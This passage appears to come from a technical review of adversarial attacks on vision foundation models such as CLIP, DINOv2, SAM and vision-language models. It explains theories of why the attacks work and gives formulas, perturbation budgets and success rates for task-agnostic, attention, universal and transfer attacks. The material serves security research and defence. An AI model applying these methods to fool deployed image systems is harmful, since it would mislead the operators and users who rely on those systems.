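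Networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features in one network should also fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the harshly relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by perturbations made for the original network, as the theory predicts. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes too, and cite another researcher who built perturbations that did not transfer and found that a network trained on them learned nothing useful.

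Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned how general non-robust features are. They made one version of CIFAR-10 containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version in four ways: with labels, by contrastive learning (which pulls altered copies of one image together and pushes other images away), by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They compared each network's accuracy with that of the same method on ordinary photographs. In the worst of the four cases, the robust version gave 79% of that accuracy and the non-robust version only 31%.

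Perturbations also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. For foundation models, this implies that a perturbation should transfer more easily between two image-text encoders than from an image-text encoder to a self-supervised one. The study's networks were small, and all four training methods used the same small image datasets, so this prediction needs to be tested on large encoders.

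### Features that share directions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to patterns in the data. A more recent theory attributes it to how a network represents many features with a limited number of values. On this view, each feature, such as fur or a wheel, is a direction in the space of the network's internal values. A space of 384 dimensions, like that of the small DINOv2 model's tokens, can contain at most 384 directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent many more features if their directions are not quite at right angles, an arrangement called superposition.

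The drawback is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05. An ordinary picture contains few of them, so the effect is negligible. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.4 adds 50 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 1 to the "cat" reading, as much as a fully active cat feature. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, but here the overlaps determine which small changes add up. Interference would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since they combine many features unrelated to cats.

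Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 values. When they changed the data so that the networks used more superposition, vulnerability generally rose. When they trained the networks on adversarial examples, superposition fell. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could not change superposition or measure it directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to separate a model's internal values into features. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which suggests less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features in ResNet18's last stage as clean images did. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition causes the vulnerability in a real network.

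Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the angles between a toy network's features to derive the best perturbation. PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The account also addresses why attacks transfer between networks, which they studied by varying how often features occurred together in the training data. Without correlations between features, networks trained from different random starting points learned different feature arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations across all features, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. When a toy network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

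Stevinson and colleagues also trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and forced the classes through a layer of only two values. The overlaps between classes in that layer predicted much of a perturbation's structure, with a correlation of 0.89, but these networks were only 59% accurate. With ten values in the layer, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap between the classes explained little about attacks on the better network. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but they had only preliminary results for those layers. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

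### What foundation models learn to resist

Ordinary training and adversarial training differ in one term. If θ stands for a network's weights and L for its loss, the two minimise

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_\theta(x)\right] \qquad \text{adversarial: } \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\delta} L_\theta(x+\delta)\right]$$

The training of CLIP and DINOv2 belongs to the first kind. CLIP's loss rewards matching images with their captions, and DINOv2's rewards consistent outputs for different crops of an image. Random crops train an encoder to ignore many changes, but a random change, like the coin tosses in the linear example, will almost never line up with the gradient. Neither loss penalises an encoder whose embedding is stable under every typical change but unstable under the worst one. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can represent a function that resists small perturbations,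 but ordinary training does not require it to learn one.

Some training objectives may make models more sensitive to small pixel changes. Contrastive learning pushes the embeddings of different images apart until they spread evenly over a sphere, even when some of those images have similar content. According to one theory, this turns small input differences into large embedding differences, so methods that do not push images apart should be more robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy) compared seven self-supervised methods and did not find this pattern. The most robust, MoCo v3, was contrastive, while DINO, which is not, did about as badly as a network trained with labels. Successive versions of MoCo became much more robust as its developers added small auxiliary networks and changed other training details, so the broad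 type of loss is a poor guide to robustness.

More training data helps against some kinds of image change. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in data. By their fitted formula, the rate falls only from about 36% to 23% over the whole range, an increase of about 18,000 times. Part of this gain may come from model size, since the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and the rate was 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in size. How the data was selected also seemed to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest rate at 10.3%, slightly better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

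However, Zimmerli and colleagues used visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and unusual artistic styles, and computed none of them from the models' gradients. Their results therefore concern a kind of robustness that, according to the linear argument, a model can have while remaining defenceless against an attacker. The small DINOv2 model that Pulfer and colleagues attacked was also trained on curated data, yet small perturbations still defeated the classifier built on it. The theories also don't make clear whether scale helps in the worst case. A larger encoder has more dimensions in which to keep features apart, but it may use them to learn more features.

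### Where the theories disagree

The theories suggest different remedies. Shrinking the images, for example, should help if the number of pixels were the root of the problem. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this on photographs of 256 by 256 pixels in 12 classes and found that adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness at full size than on shrunken versions.

Li and colleagues infer that the weakness lies partly in the models, because cleaner training data alone did not remove it. They repeated a test by Ilyas and colleagues, who had built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on this set had produced a fairly robust classifier, but little of the robustness remained when Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks.

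If superposition is the cause, an encoder with more room for its features should be harder to attack. This prediction held in the toy networks, but neither team working on superposition tested it on CLIP or DINOv2. Superposition also lets a network of a given size represent more, and Gorton and Lewis expect that removing it would reduce that capacity.

More than one of these explanations could be true. Gorton and Lewis, for example, reinterpret the relabelling experiment by suggesting that the new network may have learned about cats because the perturbations activated overlapping combinations of useful features. The theories are hard to separate because adversarial training changes all the proposed causes at once. Adversarially trained networks have smaller gradients, lower-dimensional classes and, as far as anyone can measure, less superposition. Finding any one of these properties in a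 robust network therefore doesn't show that it made the network robust.

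## Laboratory attacks with full access to the encoder

The theories explain why a small change to an image can have a large effect, but measuring the damage to a real encoder requires experiments. The most direct experiments give the attacker white-box access to the encoder. An attacker with less information must choose from the same set of permitted images, so these experiments estimate the most damage any attacker could do within a given perturbation budget. The estimate can be too low, because projected gradient descent (PGD) may miss more harmful perturbations than the ones it finds.

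### Computing an attack without the head

Most earlier attacks were task-specific. The attacker started from the output of a particular head, such as a classifier's probability for the correct label, and changed the pixels to make that output worse. Pulfer and colleagues wanted one perturbation that would damage any system built on an encoder, even if the attacker did not know what the system was for. Their task-agnostic attack uses only the encoder f and has three steps:

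1. Run a collection of ordinary images through the encoder and average their embeddings. Call the average μ.
2. Compute the embedding of the chosen image x and subtract μ from it.
3. Run PGD for 50 steps, with a budget of 8/255, to lower the cosine similarity between this centred embedding and the centred embedding of the altered image.

The attacker is looking for the perturbation δ that solves

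$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \cos\left(f(x+\delta) - \mu,\; f(x) - \mu\right)$$

The subtraction matters because the embeddings from some encoders share a large common component. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the average was (10, 0), and two very different images had the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity would be 0.98, which is almost identical. After subtraction they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. In practice, the subtraction strengthened the attack only a little. Among four encoders that Pulfer and colleagues tested, the effect was largest for MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches, where it lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%.

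The choice of layer mattered far more. The small DINOv2 model has 12 layers, and an attack on the class token in the last layer left a classifier with less than 8% accuracy. The same attack left 91.1% accuracy at the sixth layer but only 27.1% at the third. Pulfer and colleagues have no explanation for the weak results in the middle layers.

### Damage across tasks

Pulfer and colleagues also trained a segmentation head on the same frozen DINOv2 model as their classifier. Both heads were trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The segmentation score is mean intersection over union. For each class, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap is divided by the total area they cover together, and the results are averaged over the classes. The table compares their attacks, all at 40 dB, with ordinary changes to the photographs.

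| Change to the photographs | Classification accuracy (%) | Segmentation score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression at quality 50 | 95.8 | 81.2 |
| Brightness doubled | 95.3 | 81.2 |
| Blur | 94.5 | 80.3 |
| Vertical flip | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Task-agnostic attack on the patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Task-agnostic attack on the class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Attack on the classification head | 0.0 | 19.8 |
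| Attack on the segmentation head | 40.6 | 9.2 |

Random guessing among 20 classes would be right about 5% of the time. An accuracy of 0.1% therefore means that the perturbations reliably moved the embedding away from the right answer, rather than just erasing information from it.

The attack on the segmentation head did the most damage to segmentation but left classification at 40.6%, so a perturbation designed for one task can be much weaker against another. It is less clear that this holds in reverse, since the attack on the classification head cut the segmentation score to 19.8%, about as far as the task-agnostic attack on the class token did. The task-agnostic method's advantage came mainly from attacking the patch tokens. On the next larger DINOv2 model, attacking the patch tokens cut the segmentation score to 7.5%, compared with 8.9% for the attack designed for segmentation, so the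 task-specific attack had evidently not found the worst permitted perturbation.

The results also hold for systems without a trained head. An image retrieval system ranks pictures by how close their embeddings are to the query's embedding. On the easy queries in a test with photographs of Oxford buildings, the small DINOv2 model's mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the right pictures, fell from 82.1% to 0.6%. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a test with 1,000 classes, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, and the right label was among its top five guesses only 0.21% of the time. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the encoder of the original SAM, without using its prompt encoder or mask decoder, and showed examples in which the same click or box then produced a wrong outline.

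However, moving an embedding a long way does not always fool the head. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen encoders, and found that they largely resisted perturbations computed from the encoder's output features alone. This is probably because such a detector has only two possible answers, so an embedding can move far and stay on the correct side of the decision boundary. The resistance disappeared when the attacker trained a simple linear layer on top of the encoder and attacked that layer's output. Even so, no attack on the DINOv2 detectors, including PGD with full access to the detector, succeeded more than 62% of the time.

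### Ordinary distortions

Pulfer and colleagues call a system robust if it copes with ordinary changes such as compression and blur, and secure if it copes with changes designed to harm it. By these definitions, the DINOv2 classifier is robust but not secure. Doubling an image's brightness lowered the classifier's accuracy by only one percentage point, even though it raises a colour value of 100 to 200, a change about 40 times as large as the typical adversarial one.

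Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured the effect of ordinary distortions more systematically. They distorted images in nine ways, each at several strengths, and embedded them with four CLIP and two DINOv2 encoders. For each image and distortion, they found the smallest ball that contained the embeddings of all the distorted versions. Embeddings have length 1 in their setup, so the radius runs from 0, when the distortion has no effect, to 1, when it scatters the embeddings evenly in all directions. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet photographs was 0.038 for a large DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same design. Under defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP, so neither training method was more robust to every distortion.

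Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to this radius. On ImageNet, the worst distortion for CLIP was a frosted-glass blur, which reduced zero-shot accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%. A classifier on the largest DINOv2 model started at 86.6% and never fell below 82.2%. On food photographs, simulated frost lowered accuracy by 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 points for DINOv2.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the encoders are generally not robust, while Pulfer and colleagues describe their systems as clearly robust. They disagree mostly about what counts as robust. A loss of ten points could matter a lot in a medical or industrial product, but it is small compared with the loss from an attack that leaves almost no correct answers.

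Full-access experiments don't measure how likely a real attack is, because they leave out the work of finding out which encoder a product uses and getting an altered image into it intact. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not survive resizing or flipping, which limits their effect in the real world. Many products routinely resize images. A horizontal flip barely affects the DINOv2 classifier on ordinary photographs, but it moves each adversarial change to a place where the change no longer lines up with the gradient. This caveat is specific to this attack, whose loss does not reward perturbations that survive such transformations.

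### Training method, architecture and size

Çağatan and colleagues compared self-supervised methods by averaging the results of 34 attacks on ImageNet classifiers. MoCo v3 lost 46% of its accuracy, a network trained with labels lost 55%, and SwAV, which learns by grouping similar images, lost 57%. These averages are hard to interpret because the attacks vary so much in strength. One attack, which changes a single pixel, only reduced MoCo v3's accuracy from 74.6% to 72.6%.

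*Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, by Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, lists the results for each attack separately and gives the PGD budgets as 0.25 and 1, evidently meaning a quarter of a colour level and one whole level. At a quarter of a level, accuracy was 42.6% for MoCo v3, 35.4% for the network trained with labels and 26.7% for SwAV. At one level, accuracy was at most 1.2% for these three networks, 0.25% for the small DINOv2 model and 1.9% for MAE. The most resistant network, a vision transformer trained with the original DINO method, reached 8.4%. An ordinary image file cannot store a change of a quarter of a level, so the choice of training method makes a clear difference mainly against perturbations too small to save. The choice would probably make almost no difference at the usual budget of 8/255.

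Architecture had no consistent effect either. DINO's average loss of accuracy was 55% with a ResNet, an older type of network built from local filters, and 46% with a vision transformer of similar size. For MoCo v3, the loss rose from 46% with the ResNet to 61% with the transformer. Longer training helped slightly against universal perturbations and hardly at all against perturbations computed for individual images.

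The advantage of self-supervised training nearly disappeared in segmentation, where every system with a frozen encoder lost between 73% and 78% of its score on Pascal VOC. Çağatan and colleagues infer that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation module rather than the encoder. Pulfer and colleagues' result suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because they reduced the segmentation score by 86% without using the segmentation head.

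Studies disagree on whether larger encoders are harder to attack. In Pulfer and colleagues' retrieval test, the largest DINOv2 model scored 7.4% on easy queries under attack, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for the three smaller ones. The researchers suggest that smaller encoders are easier to attack because their embeddings have fewer dimensions, which fits the superposition theory's prediction that more room for features should help. But *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that the smallest of three DINOv2 encoders was the most robust under PGD at 8/255, in a system that spots defects by comparing photographs of products with a few normal examples. That system included a defence, so the test measured the encoder and the defence together. The effect of size is also difficult to isolate because Meta trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate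 the largest one.

Liu and colleagues found that, under ordinary distortions, larger CLIP encoders were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the largest DINOv2 model was more stable than the second largest.

### Attacking attention

The attacks so far change what an encoder outputs. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, instead changed how it combines information from different parts of the image. In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch takes in information from the others according to a set of weights that add up to 1. These attention weights form a matrix with one row per patch. Silva and colleagues searched for a perturbation that minimises the overlap between the original and altered matrices in the last layer:

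$$\min_{\delta} \sum_{r,c} A_{r,c}(x)\, A_{r,c}(x+\delta)$$

Here A(x) is the attention matrix for image x, and r and c index the patches. Suppose one patch's attention weights over four patches are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the weights don't change, the patch contributes 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52 to the sum. If the large weight moves to the second patch, the contribution falls to 0.07 + 0.07 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.16. The attack therefore favors perturbations that draw weight away from the patches the encoder would normally use most.

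Which attack did more harm depended on the task. Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP with a budget of 2/255 and tested how well it matched photographs with captions. In one dataset, perturbing the embedding kept every correct caption out of the top ten results for 97.4% of the photographs, compared with 74.8% for perturbing attention, probably because matching depends on a summary of the whole image.

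For tasks that depend on where things are, attention was usually a better target than embeddings. On a medium-sized DINOv2 model, the attention attack raised the average error in estimating distances from 0.46 to 1.35, and the embedding attack raised it to 1.07. An attack that used the depth-estimation head raised it to 2.74, so knowing the task still gave the attacker a large advantage. In segmentation, the attention attack reduced the score from 45% to 1.0% and the embedding attack reduced it to 4.4%, both so low that the difference would hardly matter to anyone relying on the system. A combined attack on attention and embeddings came close to the better of the two on most tasks, which suits an attacker who does not know what the encoder is used for.

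### Open vision-language models

Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, a Google model that joins SigLIP to a Gemma language model. At 40 dB, PaliGemma's score on CIDEr, which measures how closely captions resemble human-written ones, fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Even at 45 dB, where the typical change is about 1.4 colour levels, it fell to 33.0. The altered captions were often fluent descriptions of something else. For a photograph of three dogs sniffing the ground near a fire hydrant, PaliGemma described a cat eating a dead mouse on a table.

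Question answering degraded less. At 40 dB, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions, from 72.5% to 38.7% on questions about numbers, and from 76.9% to 41.6% on other questions. A model can guess about half of yes-or-no answers correctly without using the picture, and many other questions have a likely answer, so not all of the remaining accuracy shows that the encoder still conveys useful information.

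*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* compared two designs by running PGD through the whole model, including the language model. LLaVA-1.5 passes CLIP's features through a simple connector into the language model's input, while Llama 3.2 Vision feeds image features in through additional attention layers. On 500 questions about photographs, a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 87.4% to 79.0% and Llama's from 42.8% to 33.0%. At the largest budget, 255/255, LLaVA fell to 51.4% and Llama to 31.4%. The paper concludes that Llama was more robust in this setup, particularly to large perturbations, and tentatively attributes this to its design and larger training set.

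That conclusion is doubtful. Meta reports 75.2% accuracy for Llama on the full test, and the paper attributes most of the gap between that figure and its own lower one to problems such as the wrong prompt format. A model that already gets most questions wrong has less accuracy to lose. The attack also seems to have been weak. A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the photograph with any image, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Llama was more accurate at 16/255 and 128/255 than at 8/255, although every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at the larger budgets. A thorough attack would be at least as effective with a larger budget, apart from small differences due to chance.

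The same paper describes an experiment in which Schlarmann and Hein (2023) controlled the captions of OpenFlamingo, another open vision-language model, with a budget of only 1/255. LLaVA and Llama may therefore be much more vulnerable than their modest losses suggest, since those losses came from one limited attack.

### Newer models

Researchers have begun to test SAM 3, which estimates whether the requested concept appears anywhere in an image. This estimate affects whether the model outlines anything. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (2026) identifies the estimate as a weak point that a universal perturbation can exploit across different concepts. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* extends the idea to video. Its method first finds the prompts that are hardest to attack, then computes a perturbation that lowers SAM 3's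 estimate that the object is present and disrupts the memory the model uses to follow objects between frames. One perturbation worked on frames from different videos, whether the user supplied a click, a box or a phrase. Both methods use parts of SAM 3 beyond its encoder, unlike Pulfer and colleagues' attack.

The evidence for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 is less direct. Pulfer et al., Silva et al. and Liu et al. all tested DINOv2, and PaliGemma uses the first version of SigLIP. In May 2026, *Dithering Defense* (2026) still used DINOv2 and PaliGemma to evaluate a defence. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 are probably vulnerable too, because they keep much of their predecessors' training methods, which do not penalise sensitivity to worst-case perturbations. However, results for the older encoders cannot establish how vulnerable the newer ones are.

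## Transfer attacks between encoders and to systems built on them

An attacker who has downloaded an encoder has full access to it, but the system they want to fool usually differs from it. The system may use the same encoder with a private head or some retraining, or it may use a different encoder. The attacker therefore computes a perturbation on the downloaded encoder, called the surrogate, and relies on the perturbation also fooling the target system. Results for transfer between different encoders range from near failure to success on most images.

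### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, assumed that the target's loss L is roughly linear near the original image x. If an attacker computes a perturbation δ̂ on a surrogate, the target's loss then rises by about

$$L(x+\hat\delta) - L(x) \approx \hat\delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x)$$

The gradient in this formula is the target's, which the attacker has to estimate from the surrogate's. The target's loss rises most when its gradients are large, which makes it easy to attack by any method, and when they point in a similar direction to the surrogate's. If the surrogate's loss is irregular, the attack tends to climb a local peak that the target does not share, so simpler surrogates usually work better.

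The linear model from the discussion of theories shows how closely a surrogate must match its target for an attack to transfer. An attacker who knew the sign of every weight could shift the model's score by about 4.7 with a budget of 8/255. If the attacker instead copied the signs from a surrogate that agrees with the target on 55% of them, the shift would fall to about a tenth of that, or 0.47. This is still about 40 times the typical effect of random signs, but it is too small to overturn a 90% confident answer, which has a score of 2.2. Overturning that answer would require agreement on about 73% of the signs, or about 66% with a budget of 12/255.

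Demontis and colleagues also distinguish attackers who look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate from those who use the largest change allowed to make it misclassify as confidently as possible. The second kind of attack transfers better because it leaves a margin for differences between the surrogate and the target. The experiments covered handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, with models far smaller than CLIP or DINOv2.

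### Systems that reuse the attacker's encoder

Developers often fine-tune a public encoder for a particular task. Pulfer and colleagues tested whether this protects the resulting system. They computed attacks on the public, medium-sized versions of DINOv2, MAE and MSN (another self-supervised encoder). They then tested the altered images on classifiers with an unchanged encoder and on classifiers whose encoder they had fine-tuned in one of two ways. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on attacked images of ten easily recognised kinds of object.

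| Public encoder | Part attacked | Accuracy, no fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, LoRA fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy, full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Encoder only | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| DINOv2 | Encoder and head | 4.4 | 5.0 | 92.0 |
| MAE | Encoder only | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MAE | Encoder and head | 5.9 | 6.1 | 77.1 |
| MSN | Encoder only | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |
| MSN | Encoder and head | 5.1 | 6.0 | 75.7 |

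LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. It replaces a weight matrix W with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A. In the medium-sized DINOv2 model, W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or 589,824 weights. Pulfer and colleagues used a rank of 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they hold 12,288 numbers. They applied the correction to two matrices in the attention part of each of the 12 layers. Training therefore adjusted about 295,000 numbers in a model of 85 million.

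The tuned encoder still does most of its computation with the public weights, so its gradients probably point in much the same direction as before. The training also used ordinary images, so it did not train the encoder to resist adversarial ones. This explanation fits the analysis by Demontis and colleagues, although Pulfer and colleagues did not measure the gradients.

After full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, perturbations computed on the public version of DINOv2 did little harm. The tuned model scored 92.4% under attack, higher than the 90.5% that the classifier with an unchanged encoder scored on clean images. But this result applies only to those perturbations. An attacker who obtained the tuned weights could compute new ones, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning would prevent them from working.

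Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, examined reuse on a much larger scale. They built 352 classifiers from 21 families of public encoders, using four fine-tuning techniques and four datasets. They attacked each classifier using others built on the same encoder as surrogates, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. They also tried a "backbone attack", which runs PGD on the public encoder alone. It outperformed a strong attack based on querying the target and often came close to white-box success. Having the encoder's weights helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the target. A company that names its encoder therefore gives attackers substantial help, even if it keeps its training data and tuning method secret.

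These results look worse for developers than those in the last column of the table above. One reason may be that Arakelyan and colleagues pool results across several degrees of tuning, so strong transfer to lightly tuned targets could obscure weak transfer to fully tuned ones. They also used older encoders, which did not include CLIP or DINOv2.

In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations of at most 10 colour levels on SAM's public encoder and tested them on systems that other developers had built from it. A system that maps roads from satellite images recovered 67.9% of the network on clean images and 20.0% under attack. The average precision of Grounded-SAM, which outlines objects named in a text prompt, fell from 51.3% to 28.9%. In a shadow detector, the average of the error rates for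 shadowed and unshadowed areas rose from 1.0% to 13.2%, still well below the 50% that guessing would give.

An ordinary attack on the same encoder, using gradient steps with momentum, left the road mapper at 34.1% and the shadow detector with an error of only 3.0%. Qin and colleagues improved on it by searching for a region of perturbations that disrupt the encoder and picking one at random. A broad region is less likely than a single point to be a local peak specific to the surrogate. They also steered the altered image's embedding towards the average embedding of 40 of SAM's training images, which in one comparison raised the shadow detector's error from 6.0% to 11.5%. They argue that gradients computed on shadow photographs and satellite images transfer poorly unless the attacker corrects for how these images differ from SAM's training data.

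The shadow detector used adapters, which are small trainable modules added to a frozen encoder. Like LoRA, adapters leave the public weights in place. But Qin and colleagues say they also attacked a fully fine-tuned encoder, which by elimination was the road mapper's, so full fine-tuning evidently does not always stop a stronger attack.

By contrast, attacks transferred poorly between CLIP and a detector derived from it. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, attacked the original CLIP and DenseCLIP, an object detector built by fine-tuning CLIP's encoder. A PGD attack on CLIP with a budget of 8/255 reduced the share of photographs for which it found the right caption from 46.2% to 0.1%, but the same images lowered DenseCLIP's detection score only from 24.0 to 20.3. An attack on DenseCLIP reduced its detection score to zero, but CLIP still found the right caption for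 42.1% of photographs. Adding the two models' losses together didn't solve the transfer problem, because their gradients often pointed in different directions and the detector's dominated.

Liu and colleagues then used three-quarters of the budget on the detector and the rest on CLIP, one after the other. The resulting images cut the detection score by 78.8% and CLIP's caption retrieval by 99.5%. The attacker needs the weights of both models, so the experiment shows that one image can fool both CLIP and its derivative, but not that an attack on public CLIP will work on a private derivative. The weak transfer may have more than one cause. Fine-tuning changed the encoder, but detection also relies more on local features than caption matching does.

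### One perturbation for many CLIP encoders

Huang and colleagues designed X-Transfer, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, for an attacker who doesn't know which image-text encoder the target uses. It produces a single universal perturbation with a budget of 12/255. As in the task-agnostic attack, the aim is to lower the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered image, but here the attacker averages over many images and k surrogate encoders:

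$$\min_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \cos\left(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(x)\right)\right]$$

The attacker starts with a pool of 16, 32 or 64 CLIP encoders. Running all of them at every step would be slow, so X-Transfer uses only a few at a time and favours those that the perturbation has not yet fooled. It gives each encoder j a score:

$$\text{score}_j = R_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_j}}$$

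R_j is a running average of the cosine similarity for encoder j, which stays high while the perturbation has little effect on that encoder. The second term favours encoders the attack has seldom tried, where n_j is the number of times it has picked encoder j and n is the total number of picks. Suppose that after 1,000 picks, one encoder has an average similarity of 0.6 and 100 picks, while another has 0.3 and 10 picks. Their scores are about 0.97 and 1.48, so the attack picks the second encoder next, even though the perturbation seemed to affect it more.

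Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine CLIP-type encoders outside the pool, including OpenAI's CLIP and a version of SigLIP, and on four vision-language models. They define the success rate as the relative fall in score, so a drop in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. Each of the last two rows in the table is an average over the four vision-language models on one dataset.

| Task | 1 surrogate (%) | 16 surrogates (%) | 32 surrogates (%) | 64 surrogates (%) |
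|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification, eight datasets | 48.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 42.3 | 63.7 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 34.5 | 58.8 | 65.7 | 65.8 |
| Writing captions | 18.7 | 32.2 | 37.2 | 43.9 |
| Answering questions about images | 16.8 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 32.8 |

Adding the same pattern to every photograph removed about three-quarters of the encoders' zero-shot accuracy. The vision-language models lost less, and their losses varied widely. With 64 surrogates, the attack's success rate on captioning was 64.1% for BLIP-2 but 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. On questions about photographs taken by blind people, MiniGPT-4 lost 4.0% of its score.

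Variety among the surrogates seems to matter more than the rule for choosing them. When Huang and colleagues picked encoders at random from the pool of 16, their attacks on classification succeeded 66.9% of the time on average, compared with 69.2% for their scoring rule and 48.4% for a single fixed surrogate. Using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16 and took 0.3 days of GPU time instead of 8, so an attacker could make such a perturbation in about seven hours on one suitable GPU, then reuse it indefinitely. The surrogate's architecture also mattered, as ResNet encoders made poor surrogates for vision transformers, while attacks computed on vision transformers could carry over to ResNets.

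### Weaker transfer between other encoders

Pulfer and colleagues tested attacks between 18 self-supervised encoders. At 40 dB, the attacks rarely transferred, and there was no clear pattern to which ones did. DINO and MSN were the most susceptible. Transfer was more likely between different sizes of the same model, but still inconsistent.

*Backbone is All You Need* compares attacks on detectors of AI-generated images built on CLIP, DINOv2 and Swin, a vision transformer trained with labels. Perturbations computed on CLIP or Swin, with a budget of 8/255, flipped only 8% to 10% of the DINOv2 detector's correct answers. Perturbations computed on DINOv2 succeeded more often, at 31% on CLIP and 28% on Swin. The success rate between CLIP and Swin was about 56%.

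Researchers attacking vision-language models usually assume that the attacker's surrogate is identical or very similar to the target's encoder. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. They tested seven existing attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, computing six on a large CLIP encoder and one on the whole of BLIP-2, and used a language model to judge whether the resulting captions were wrong. The best attack succeeded on 97% of images for OpenFlamingo, but success rates on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 ranged from 13.4% to 31.6%. On LLaVA, which also uses a CLIP encoder, none of the seven succeeded on more than 46% of images.

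Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures partly to models relying on different parts of an image. They took the 20% of patches most important to each of two models and measured the overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 for SigLIP and the large CLIP encoder and 0.112 for LLaVA and the same CLIP encoder, both close to the value of about 0.111 expected by chance. Their own attack concentrates on regions that match a description of the image, and it raised the success rate to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3. However, it fixes only the average budget at 8/255, so pixels in those regions can change by more than 8 levels, which may explain some of the improvement over the older attacks.

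### Why the results disagree

Weak attacks explain a large part of the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues repeated some of their tests at 32 dB, where the typical change is about 6.4 colour levels instead of 2.55. They used a single surrogate, iBOT, whose training method Meta later built into DINOv2. They compared plain PGD with PGD with momentum and with SIA, which varies the image's appearance block by block while computing the gradient. The table shows the target classifiers' accuracy.

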